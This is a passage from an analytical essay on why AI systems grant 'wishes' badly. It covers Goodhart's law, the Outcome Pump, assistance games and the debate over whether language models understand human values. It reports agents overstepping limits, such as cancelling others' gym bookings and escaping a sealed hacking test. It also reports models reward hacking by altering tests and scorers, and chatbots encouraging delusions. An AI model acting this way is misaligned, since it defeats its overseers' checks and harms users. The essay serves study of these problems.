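The gym class is the clearest case, and it closely resembles "The Monkey's Paw". The user got a place, but the agent got it by means the user had not thought to rule out. The deleted database may have been an ordinary blunder. The hacking test is more complicated, because OpenAI had switched off the model's usual safeguards to find out how well it could attack. Raghavan and Schneier write that the model was stealing the answers. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. On either account, nobody had asked them to break into a company. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) points out that filtering out bad instructions would not have prevented this, because there was nothing wrong with the instructions.

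A commenter on the essay objected that Midas could easily have worded his wish better, for example by asking to turn only rocks into gold. This is true, and narrow requests are often sensible. But Midas would have had to notice the danger first, and people give agents many requests without imagining how they could go wrong.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* that all requests are incomplete. If you ask a friend for coffee, you do not add that you don't want a bag of raw beans or a cup taken from a stranger. They borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which one person asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and the other says yes, in the cells of the eggplant. People mostly understand each other's requests because they share enough background to guess what someone means, or know when to ask.

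An agent can fail in two ways. It may misread the request, as Dionysus did when he took Midas's wish literally. If you ask it to deal with spam calls, it might change your phone number. Or it may do what was asked but cause harm along the way, like the golem of Prague, a clay figure that guarded its community so relentlessly that somebody had to stop it. If you ask it for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else. An agent can make both mistakes in the same task.

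The genie coefficient would measure how far an agent's actions differ from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Testers would give agents tasks with tempting shortcuts, in a sealed copy of a real system, and give more weight to failures that would do more harm. They would also have to mark down agents that refused or asked endless questions, or an agent could get a perfect score by doing nothing. The measure is still a proposal and has no results yet. A commenter doubted that anyone could run such tests safely, since OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a supposedly sealed test.

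### The Outcome Pump

Agents have some understanding of language, so it can be unclear whether the wish or the agent caused a failure. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky avoids this problem by imagining a genie with no mind, which he calls the Outcome Pump.

The pump contains a tiny time machine, which resets time unless a stated condition holds. If you set it to reset until a coin lands heads and then toss the coin, you will see heads. The pump can also make some outcomes more likely without making them certain. Suppose it resets time with a probability of 99% after heads and 1% after tails. The odds then go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the probability that a future o is the one that lasts is

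P(o lasts) = p(o) × (1 − r(o)) ÷ (the sum of p × (1 − r) over all possible futures)

Here p(o) is the probability of future o without the pump, and r(o) is the probability that the pump resets time if o happens. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for tails and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for heads.

Now suppose that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You use a wheelchair and cannot go in, but you have an Outcome Pump in your pocket. It goes like this:

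1. The pump does not understand English, so you cannot simply ask it to save her. It does have a scanner that can match shapes.
2. You hold up a photograph of your mother so that the pump can find her.
3. You tell it to measure her distance from the centre of the building. The further away she gets, the less likely it is to reset time.
4. You press Enter and look around for a fire engine.
5. The gas main under the building explodes and throws her body high into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from the centre.

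You wanted your mother to live, but you asked for her to be further from the building, and the pump has done what you asked. Yudkowsky thinks the wish sounds safe because people don't consider plans they would find horrifying. A neighbour who heard you shout for help might run in or ignore you, but it would not occur to him to blow up the building.

The explosion also depends on asking for as much distance as possible. Suppose a firefighter had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her 20 metres from the centre, and an explosion had a one in a million chance of throwing her 200 metres. If you had only asked for her to be outside, the rescue would still be 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. But suppose each extra 20 metres makes the pump ten times as likely to keep a future. The explosion throws her 180 metres farther than the firefighter carries her, so the pump is a billion times as likely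 to keep it, which makes the explosion 100,000 times as likely as the rescue.

Yudkowsky's claim that no wish is safe with the pump seems too strong for easy wishes with a simple yes-or-no condition, because the pump will usually grant such a wish in one of the ways it might have come true anyway. But if a normal rescue is almost impossible, strange and unlikely events may make up most of the futures in which your mother gets out.

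### Why more clauses do not solve it

The obvious fix, forbidding explosions, fails in Yudkowsky's story because your mother then falls out of a window and breaks her neck. If you forbid falls too, the pump might produce an outcome in which the building burns down and someone carries out her body. Yudkowsky also mentions the Open-Source Wish Project, whose volunteers tried to write wishes with no loopholes. Version 1.1 of their wish for immortality specified how many days a year the wisher could be ill.

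According to Yudkowsky, the clauses never end because nobody's brain contains a list of forbidden events. You object to the explosion because you can see that it would kill your mother, and you want her to live. Each clause records one such judgement about one kind of future. Adding clauses is like trying to teach a machine arithmetic by writing down that 15 plus 15 is 30, that 15 plus 16 is 31, and so on, without telling it how to add.

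Wishing for her to be alive and well would be better, but it would still leave much out. You would not want her to survive with terrible burns, or for the rescue to traumatise her. You would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person. It might matter whether she had only eighteen months to live. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In his view, a finite description could cover every judgement a person would make, but it would be long, and nobody can know in advance which parts of it a particular wish will need.

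People also have trouble seeing loopholes because they tend to think of solutions they would choose themselves. Yudkowsky gives the example of some early biologists who expected that if nature favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When researchers selected for small groups in the laboratory, the animals evolved to be cannibals and ate immature females especially. This kept numbers down, but the biologists had not thought of it.

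In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe an electricity company that tells a very capable coding agent to reduce the number of power cuts and keep passing regular safety simulations. Most of the cuts happen because equipment shuts itself down when a reading becomes dangerous, so the agent raises the limits that trigger a shutdown. It then changes the simulator so that the system still passes. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can nearly always patch a particular failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

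Yudkowsky divides genies into three kinds:

- You can safely tell some genies, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for."
- With other genies, no wish is safe.
- Some genies are not very powerful or intelligent.

He classes the Outcome Pump as the second kind. The first kind would have to share all the standards you use to judge outcomes, so you wouldn't need to make a wish at all. People are used to the third kind, because most machines can do so little that a badly worded instruction does limited damage.

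In a note he added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky says he meant that what we would need a superintelligence to want is complicated. He says people misread him as claiming that it could not understand what humans value. Whether a machine that understood us would still take our wishes literally is a separate question.

### Goodhart's law and the thing left out

Wiener's bottle factory is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The number of bottles is a reasonable sign of how well a factory is doing until someone tells the factory to make as many as possible. One reason a measure stops being a good sign is that extreme cases can produce huge errors in a score. A simpler reason is that the measure leaves something out, and raising the measure uses up resources needed for what was left out.

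Midas shows how this works. Suppose he has 10 units of matter, which he can keep as food or turn into gold. Call the gold x and the food y. He values both, and each extra unit matters less the more he already has, so the true value of his situation is

U = ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. He starts with 2 units of gold and 8 of food, and wishes only for gold.

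| Gold (x) | Food (y) | True value (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the wish makes Midas better off. The value rises until he has 5 units each of gold and food, then falls back to its starting level when he has 8 units of gold. After that he is worse off than before the wish, and the value falls without limit as the food runs out. If Midas judged the genie by its early results, he would think it was working very well.

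Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. A person values L features of the world, such as gold, food and company, and more of each is better. Physical limits mean that only some combinations are possible. The person gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of the features, and the machine pursues it as far as it can. Their main theorem is that the person can end up worse off than any level one cares to name, whichever features the goal mentions, under these conditions:

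- **Trade-offs become bad enough.** For any level of value u, the set of possible worlds worth at least u is compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, if you push the world too far in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u.
- **Something left out can fall far enough.** At least one feature that the goal omits has a sufficiently low minimum.
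- **The goal stays the same.** Nobody changes it or stops the machine.

The proof starts with the world that scores highest on the machine's goal among all those still worth at least u to the person. From there, the machine can reduce a feature its goal omits, use the freed resources to increase one its goal includes, and get a higher score. So the highest scores must lie in worlds worth less than u to the person. Conversely, if the set of acceptable worlds is not compact, some incomplete goals do not have this result.

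The theorem's result depends on its conditions, as small changes to the Midas example show. If Midas were guaranteed at least 3 units of food, the wish would leave him with 7 units of gold and a value of 3.04, which is better than where he began. If every unit of gold or food were worth the same to him, so that U was x + y, turning one into the other would make no difference. The theorem therefore does not show that every incomplete wish ends badly. But many things that people value bring diminishing returns, and a future can go very badly if some of them run out.

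Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful interactions, varied content and the wellbeing of the community. They can easily measure revenue but can barely measure wellbeing, so they tell the system to increase revenue and interactions. In the model, the total benefit rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four goals they choose.

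A goal can also go wrong by including something it should leave out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that has to pass through a useful intermediate stage to reach its real goal. If its designers also give it a small reward for being at that stage, it may stay there forever. Reaching the real goal brings a much larger reward, but only rarely, whereas the small reward keeps coming. Similarly, someone who saves money to travel might come to enjoy watching the balance grow and never take the trip.

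### How much a safe wish would have to contain

The omitted features would not be a problem if people could list everything they value. Marklund and colleagues try to work out how much information this would take. They consider a very capable machine with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. When most goals would lead to terrible results, the minimum amount of information the designers must supply about their own preferences is roughly

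bits ≥ (V ÷ p) × log₂(1 ÷ ε)

V is the value below which a result counts as catastrophic, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. ε is the very small value of the result if the machine pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. p is the highest chance that the machine could bring about any one particular outcome. p matters because many good outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designers also have to specify alternatives. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being possible, they need to specify about a million.

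The amount of information needed depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes and that the designers might need millions or billions of alternatives, which would be hopeless. But with V at 0.5, ε at one in a million and p at one in a billion, the bound is a little over a gigabyte, which is not hopeless.

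The theorem also assumes that outcomes are unrelated, so learning how people feel about one gives the machine no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the machine would probably still need far too much information. However, they still treat the groups as unrelated to each other. A machine that had learned from human writing would already know that people who dislike explosions usually dislike fires too. The result is most convincing for a machine that starts with no idea of what people want.

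### A machine that does not maximise

All these arguments assume that the machine pushes its goal as far as it can. People rarely pursue their goals that far. The language models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not even work harder for outcomes they preferred. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training before release, so the released model has fixed weights and is not explicitly maximising anything. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave open when such a model would be safe. If maximising is the problem, people could try to build machines that deliberately do less than they can.

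One way is to limit effort. Developers can stop training early, or penalise a model for moving too far from how it behaved before. In the second method, the machine chooses its behaviour to maximise

λ × (expected reward) − (distance from its earlier behaviour)

where a larger λ means that it pursues the reward harder. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a goal containing very little information about what people want can do some good if the designers choose the right goal and keep λ low enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. In the Midas example, stopping anywhere before 8 units of gold would leave him better off. But the best place to stop is 5, and he can only work that out by taking food into account, which is what he forgot to do. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists without showing how to find it. A strict limit also gives up much of what people want from a superintelligence,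 such as cures that nobody knows how to look for.

Another version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Instead of choosing the plan with the highest score, the machine picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the plans a person might have chosen. No plan can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was for the person, so a disaster that people would choose once in a million times happens at most once in 10,000. The Outcome Pump has the same property when its only condition is that your mother is outside and she had a 1 in 100 chance of getting out. The protection gets weaker as the wish gets harder, because the machine has to pick from a smaller fraction of plans. It also gets weaker with use, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision adds up over millions of decisions.

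People could instead limit side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine keeps every feature its goal omits exactly as it was, and the goal values the rest correctly, then any progress toward the goal is a real improvement. But this would not help Midas. If his food has to stay at 8 units, none of it can become gold, and he gets nothing. Most useful actions change something else. The machine would also need to know which features to protect, and the original problem was that nobody could list them all. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world as a whole, for example by comparing it with how it would have been if the AI had never existed. A heavily penalised machine might refuse to cure a common disease, because the cure would change millions of lives.

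A stopping rule would have saved the sorcerer's apprentice, who could have told the broom to stop when the water barrel was full. Whether such a rule works on a more capable machine depends on the machine's goal. If its goal is to be as certain as possible that the barrel is full, it can always check again, or store more water in case of a leak. The rule also has to cover the danger that arises. Wiener thought that fail-safe devices were useful against known dangers but of very little value against those nobody had recognised.

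People could also watch the machine and switch it off when things go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that if the machine might waste resources, the only way to guarantee avoiding a loss is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of food for a speck of gold before anybody reacted. If it never wastes anything, the person doesn't have to write a complete wish. They can name the features that matter most at that moment, let the machine make a little progress, and change the goal when something else becomes more important. At the start, an extra unit of gold is worth about 1/2 to Midas and an extra unit of food about 1/8, so he should ask for gold. He should stop when he has 5 units of each, because an extra unit of either is then worth the same to him.

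This is probably the most promising of these methods, and it is close to how people normally deal with each other. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the machine could also ask about outcomes it was unsure of, and learn what people want by observing the world. However, somebody has to notice in time that the goal needs changing, and an off switch is not much use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared people overseeing a fast machine to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

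The machine must also leave people able to change its goal. Yudkowsky gives the Outcome Pump an Emergency Regret Button. If anyone presses it, the pump is almost certain to reset time. The button is meant to rule out any future that you would badly regret, but it rules out only futures in which you press it. In the story, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes you when you have barely started to reach for the button.

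## Whether a machine that understands us still grants wishes badly

The Outcome Pump could not understand what its owner said, but a language model can. If someone tells it that their mother is trapped in a burning building, it will tell them to call the fire service, without needing to be told that she should come out alive. Many people therefore think the worry about literal-minded genies is out of date, but Yudkowsky and others reply that a machine might know exactly what we mean and still not do it.

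### The literal genie as a failed product

Programmers were making the optimistic case long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Using computers to find a cure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how someone might use software to find a cancer drug. They would build a simplified model of healthy and cancerous cells, and score a chemical highly if it disrupts the cancer cells and spares the others. A program would then search for the chemical with the best score. If they typed "cure cancer" into this program, they would get an error message. The search could not produce a plan to cure cancer by killing all the patients, because the model contains only cells.

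A machine that responded to spoken wishes would have to be very different, because to understand the words it would need to work out what led the speaker to say them. Someone who wishes for an end to cancer isn't prompted by the thought that killing everyone would end it, so the post argues that finding the murderous reading would be a separate and difficult job. The post denies that there is a real difference, for a machine like this, between doing what it is told and doing what is meant. A genie that does only what it is told sounds easier to build because it would be a worse product and sell for less.

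The history of chatbots partly supports this argument. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained to follow their instructions over answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make models that understand what users mean, and they did so.

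One commenter on the post pointed out that some dangerous goals require no understanding of people. For example, someone could define in purely mathematical terms the goal of proving a particular theorem using any resources in the outside world. Another commenter imagined a film in which a machine with this goal enslaves humanity to build more processors, until the hero proves the theorem with pen and paper. The post's author answered that it would be easier for the machine to interfere with the program that checks the proof, which would spare humanity but leave the mathematicians without a proof.

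Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* makes a related argument about an AI that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Most of us would think a person who proposed this was insane. Loosemore finds it inconsistent to call a machine superintelligent while supposing it thinks benevolence could mean doing something violent to people against their will. He adds that real developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems. The machine could have a rule that it must ask its programmers before carrying out any plan that seems to conflict with what they intended.

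Yudkowsky agreed that such a check would be an extremely good idea, but worried that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore replied that it would have to ask them about the rewiring first. He thinks the machine goes wrong in Yudkowsky's example only because Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that it puts efficiency above everything else, including the check. He also thinks these stories are about a rigid kind of AI based on formal logic, and that a mind more like a brain, in which many weak considerations affect each decision, would pay more attention to context. Language models are neural networks, so in this respect they are closer to the kind of AI he preferred.

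*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, says that he misunderstood Yudkowsky's worry. Yudkowsky expects the machine to hear its programmers' protests, understand them perfectly, and realise that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because nobody had given it the goal of doing what they intended, not because it was too sure of its conclusions to listen. Loosemore's check would prevent this if the machine always put it first. But developers would have to give the machine that priority, and they can't write one into a language model as they could into a conventional program.

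### A model that can judge outcomes

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts that understanding human values is different from caring about them, but argues that language models are still good news. He thinks researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, used to describe two hard problems. The first was to specify human values accurately enough for a machine to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and the second was to make an AI pursue those values. He argues that GPT-4 showed the first problem to be easier than they had expected.

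Developers need an account of human values that they can consult, because an AI that understands those values might still lie about them or say nothing. Barnett points out that GPT-4 usually gives a reasonable answer when people describe an outcome and ask whether it is good or bad. He expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could then use a model's answers as their account of human values. They would still have to make an AI care about those answers, but this might be simpler than making it care about everything the answers take into account.

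On this view, the complexity of human values matters much less than it seemed. Arbital's *Complexity of value* defines the idea for an AI that gets no further information from humans once its makers finish it. To act well, such an AI would need preferences that contain a great deal of data. Barnett thinks this shows only that an AI must learn human values, because nobody could write them all down. Language models have learned a great deal about them from human writing.

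Barnett quotes a 2016 paper as evidence that MIRI once thought the first problem hard. In it, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse plays the sorcerer's apprentice, and called the flood pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect AIs of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or similar tasks.

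Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to master language only just before they became extremely powerful, too late for anyone to make use of it. In 2010, somebody remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember the line. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, assumed a similar order of events when he argued in 2013 that a superintelligence's understanding would not help the people who built it. They would have to give the machine a goal while it was still simple, and by the time it understood what they had meant, it would have no reason to change its goal.

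The order was reversed for language models, which could discuss ethics sensibly years before anyone thought they could take over the world. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would be as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their expectations. Soares was not surprised, because he recalls predicting in 2021 or 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that GPT-3 already existed by then, and that Barnett was asking how people should have changed their minds since 2007.

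### Knowing a wish and wanting to fulfil it

Yudkowsky says he left AI out of the main example in his essay on wishes because the essay was about what goals a superintelligence would need to have, not what it could understand. When Barnett raised his argument in the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect judge of outcomes might simplify some approaches. But he thought they would still be too hard, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal, however well they can describe it.

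He also objected to the idea that developers could simply connect a judge of outcomes to an AI. The judge has to exist physically. If the judge is a person who presses a button when things go well, an AI that wants the button pressed may discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to press the button. Barnett replied that people can usually evaluate work more easily than produce it, and can use other programs to help them check. He is optimistic that the supervisors would nearly always stay in control.

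Yudkowsky's side also offers an explanation for why a machine would learn facts more reliably than values. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, and the poor reasoning behind those beliefs will probably lead to mistakes in other subjects too. But a machine that cares nothing for human welfare can be excellent at chemistry, so getting better at chemistry will not make it care. Developers have to work on its values separately, which will be harder the more complicated those values are.

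A critic answered that training can penalize anything its designers choose. If half of the examples test whether the model behaves well, training will penalize bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. The reply was that a scheming machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could earn the same score by behaving well for the time being. Examples of good behaviour therefore cannot guarantee good values, though this argument does not establish how often training would produce such a machine.

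In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might understand morality without caring about it. But he finds it more plausible that GPT-4 would also behave well in new situations, as we would expect of a person who behaved well. He also accepts that GPT-4's good behaviour does not imply that a machine smarter than humans would be easy to align.

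### How good the judge has to be

Barnett and his critics therefore agree on much. He does not say that MIRI predicted a superintelligence would be too stupid to understand us, or that GPT-4 cares about human welfare. They accept that understanding is the easier part. Apart from motivation, they still disagree about how accurate a statement of human values has to be.

Barnett thinks a judge about as good as an ordinary person should be enough. He points out that in the essay on wishes, the standard was all the judgements you yourself would make, which are already in your brain. His critics at MIRI think the standard has to be much higher than "pretty good". In their view, ordinary people can't state their values in a form that a superintelligence could safely pursue as hard as it can.

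The answer depends on how people use the model as a judge. If it only has to look at a few ordinary plans and reject the terrible ones, judgement as good as a sensible person's is usually enough. It is much riskier to have a superintelligence search every possible future for the one the model rates highest. A search of this kind produced the images of static that models classified as kittens.

Barnett seems right that models have made it much easier to say what we want, and his critics seem right that this is not yet a goal anyone could safely give a superintelligence. A model's judgement is more useful as a check on plans than as something to maximise. Even as a check, it becomes less reliable if a clever machine searches for plans that will pass.

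### Chatbots and delusions

Yudkowsky and Soares think present AI systems already show a gap between understanding and caring. They cite chatbots that encourage people's delusions. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a Reddit thread started in late April 2025 by a user whose partner had come to believe, while using ChatGPT, that he was a superior human with the answers to the universe. The thread received more than 1,500 replies, many of them about friends or relatives who had developed similar beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the problem persisted despite AI companies' efforts to fix it.

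Such cases fit the argument because, as Soares has pointed out, models can identify the better response when asked directly. There are two reasons for caution. First, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, report one case of new-onset psychosis, but write that it remains unclear how often chatbots cause new illness and how often they worsen an existing one. Second, a model that can describe psychosis may fail to recognise it in the person it is talking to. A long conversation may change what the model predicts will come next, and the user and the chatbot may gradually reinforce each other's beliefs. Part of the problem would then be poor understanding. To show that a model understands but does not care, we would need to know that it recognises the harm while causing it.

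### Reward hacking

Models' cheating on tests comes closer to providing this evidence. This kind of reward hacking can arise naturally when an automatic check decides the reward. Schneier and Raghavan write that some models accidentally learn that cheating is a way to win.

Suppose a model passes a programming task 20% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it cheats, and its developers catch half of the successful cheats and give them no reward. The average reward is then 0.45 for cheating and 0.2 for honest work, so training will reinforce cheating. If the model learns to pass honestly more than 45% of the time, training will favor honest work instead. We should therefore expect cheating mostly on tasks that are hard to do and easy to fake.

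METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring program, or got hold of the answers the scoring program used to check their work. The models seemed to understand what people wanted, because when the researchers asked, they acknowledged that users had not had this in mind. Schneier and Raghavan mention another study, in which models under pressure used tools they had been explicitly told to leave alone.

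This is good evidence that a model can understand a request and do something else. It goes further than the cases of delusion because the model itself identifies the difference. However, a model's later answer doesn't prove that it was thinking about the user's wishes while it cheated, since it may have worked them out only when someone asked. A model might also treat a test as a puzzle in which only the score counts, much as people use tricks in a game that they would never use at work.

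In the same report, METR says that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a small set of difficult AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of more than 1,000 attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the model could see exactly how its work would be scored in the first set. In most of the other attempts, o3 did not fake the result, though it sometimes failed. Millions of people ask chatbots to shorten a letter or plan a meal, and they rarely have to explain that the letter should still make sense or that the meal should be safe to eat. Barnett's prediction about the cauldron has held up well for requests like these, but less well for agents that can act without supervision, such as the one that cancelled other people's gym reservations.

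Cheating has since made it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust, partly because its tasks are too short to measure such capable models well.

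The spread also counts against the claim that there is no real distinction between "told" and "meant". A tester who accepts whatever passes the check gets a much larger number than one who accepts only what the task was meant to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently passed many of METR's checks without doing the work the checks were supposed to detect. Commercial pressure may not remove this behavior, because a literal genie fails as a product only when customers can tell, and they will notice a useless answer much sooner than a faked one.

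### Machines that do not know what people want

A different approach is to leave the goal open. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives the example of YouTube, which used AI to recommend videos so as to maximise viewing time. The kind of system Russell proposes would treat the hours someone spends watching as only weak evidence of what they want, since people also watch things they regret.

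*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with two players, a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person values. The person knows those values, and the machine has to learn them from what the person does and says. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

Russell gives an example in *Human Compatible* with paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the machine doesn't know. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.53, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But if she did that with the machine watching, it would conclude that she strongly prefers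 them and make 90 more, worth 47.7 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, and the machine does better to treat that as a sign that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each. They adapt to each other even though nobody has told the machine what θ is.

Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to ask. Imagine that someone tells a household machine to clear out the garage, and it finds an old bicycle. If the owner does not want the bicycle, throwing it away is worth 10 to her. If she loves it, throwing it away costs her 60. Leaving it there is worth 0, and interrupting her with a question costs 1. If p is the probability that she does not want it, and she will answer correctly, the choices are worth

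throw it away: 10p − 60(1 − p)

ask first: 10p − 1

The first line includes the loss if the machine is wrong, but the second doesn't, because the machine leaves the bicycle alone if she says she loves it.

| Machine's confidence that she does not want it | Throw it away | Leave it | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −56.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 80% | −4 | 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.3 | 0 | 8.9 |

The machine should ask whenever its confidence is between 10% and about 98%. Below that range, it should leave the bicycle where it is without bothering her. Above it, the question would annoy her more than it would help. The machine asks because it wants what she wants and knows that she has information it lacks. It has no separate rule telling it to be polite or careful.

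Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine that is unsure whether its plan is good can let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person understands the situation and acts on what they want, they will switch it off only when the plan is bad. The machine therefore expects to do at least as well by leaving the switch alone as by disabling it. A machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to resist being switched off.

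### When the machine stops asking

At 99% in the table, the machine stops asking and acts. The owner would want this if the machine's confidence rests on good evidence, because questions about every broken flowerpot would be annoying. The weakness is that the machine does the same when it is confident and wrong.

Suppose a machine learning what a woman wants assumes that people keep things only because they use them or could sell them. It doesn't consider that she might keep a worthless bicycle because it belonged to her father. Each answer she gives makes it more certain about how she weighs use against price, until it thinks it has nothing left to learn. It then throws away the bicycle. If she protests, it may put this down to a passing mood, because it thinks it already knows what she wants.

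Arbital calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers only because it is uncertain loses that reason once it has taken in all the evidence it considers relevant. Much then depends on whether its original way of interpreting the evidence was right. Developers would want a rule for working out from the evidence what people truly value. Such a rule could be much simpler than a full list of human values, but in a passage Barnett quotes, Arbital says that as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had failed almost at once.

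A machine also has less reason to ask people what they want if it doubts their judgement. Suppose it is 95% sure that the bicycle is unwanted and thinks that the owner gives the wrong answer one time in five. Throwing the bicycle away is then worth 6.5 and asking is worth 6, whereas asking a perfectly reliable owner would be worth 8.5. A superintelligence might reasonably think that people are often wrong about what is good for them, which would give it a reason to overrule them if it was built to help them. Whether this is a failure depends on who is right, and the people it overrules may not be able to tell.

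Defenders of assistance games can reply that the machine's uncertainty need never disappear. People change their minds and face new choices, so a well-designed machine would always allow for the possibility that it had missed something. In the garage example, it could always assign a small probability to reasons it has not thought of. If this probability stayed above 2% or so, it would keep asking about the bicycle. But the designers would have to choose this minimum probability before the machine had gathered the evidence, and a machine whose uncertainty never shrank would never stop asking about the flowerpots.

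The approach also takes for granted what Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about. In an assistance game, the machine starts out wanting whatever the person wants and only has to find out what that is. This approach can deal with complicated wishes if developers can first give a machine the simple wish to serve somebody else. Nobody knows how to be sure of doing that with a language model. Training can reward a model for asking sensible questions and accepting the answers, and present models often do both. But a model that had learned to ask only because questions earned a good score would look the same.

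## Wishes granted as meant that still turn out badly

Suppose developers built a machine that understood every request, wanted to serve the person making it, and never took a harmful shortcut. If a man asked it to make him famous, he would become famous just as he had pictured. He might still hate being famous, and he could not blame the machine or his wording.

The psychologists Gilbert and Wilson named this mistake in *Miswanting* (2000). To miswant something is to want it and then, once you have it, not like it or like it much less than you expected. The paper opens with a line from Heraclitus: "It would not be better if things happened to men just as they want."

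### Guessing how a wish will feel

To choose a wish well, people have to predict their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide these predictions into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People usually know whether they will like something, but they are worse at predicting strength and duration. Most often they expect an event to affect them more than it does, an error Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias.

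In one experiment, college students competed in a simulated dating game for a hypothetical date. The researchers chose the winners at random and then asked the players about their mood. Other students only predicted how they would feel. Every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and on average the winners were happier than the losers. But the forecasters overestimated how good or bad they would feel.

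In another version, the students could choose a dose of a herbal drug that supposedly improved their mood. Those who imagined losing asked for a significantly higher dose than those who had actually lost. A genie that filled the orders in advance would have given students more of the drug than they wanted once they had lost.

This bias can make a bad wish look good. In a made-up example, a man wishes for a grand house far from his work. A pleasure's total is its average strength multiplied by the number of days it lasts, and he expects a pleasure of strength 8 for 100 days, or 800. The longer journey takes away 2 a day for the 200 days he plans to stay, or 400, so he expects to end up 400 better off. If the pleasure really has strength 6 and lasts 20 days, it totals only 120, and the wish leaves him 280 worse off.

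The bias does less harm when the wisher gives up nothing to get his wish. Someone who overestimates every pleasure by the same factor will still rank his wishes correctly and will only be disappointed. Projection bias, another error listed in the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), seems more dangerous for wishers. It means exaggerating how closely your future tastes will resemble your present ones. A twenty-year-old who let a genie settle the rest of his life might choose the wrong things altogether.

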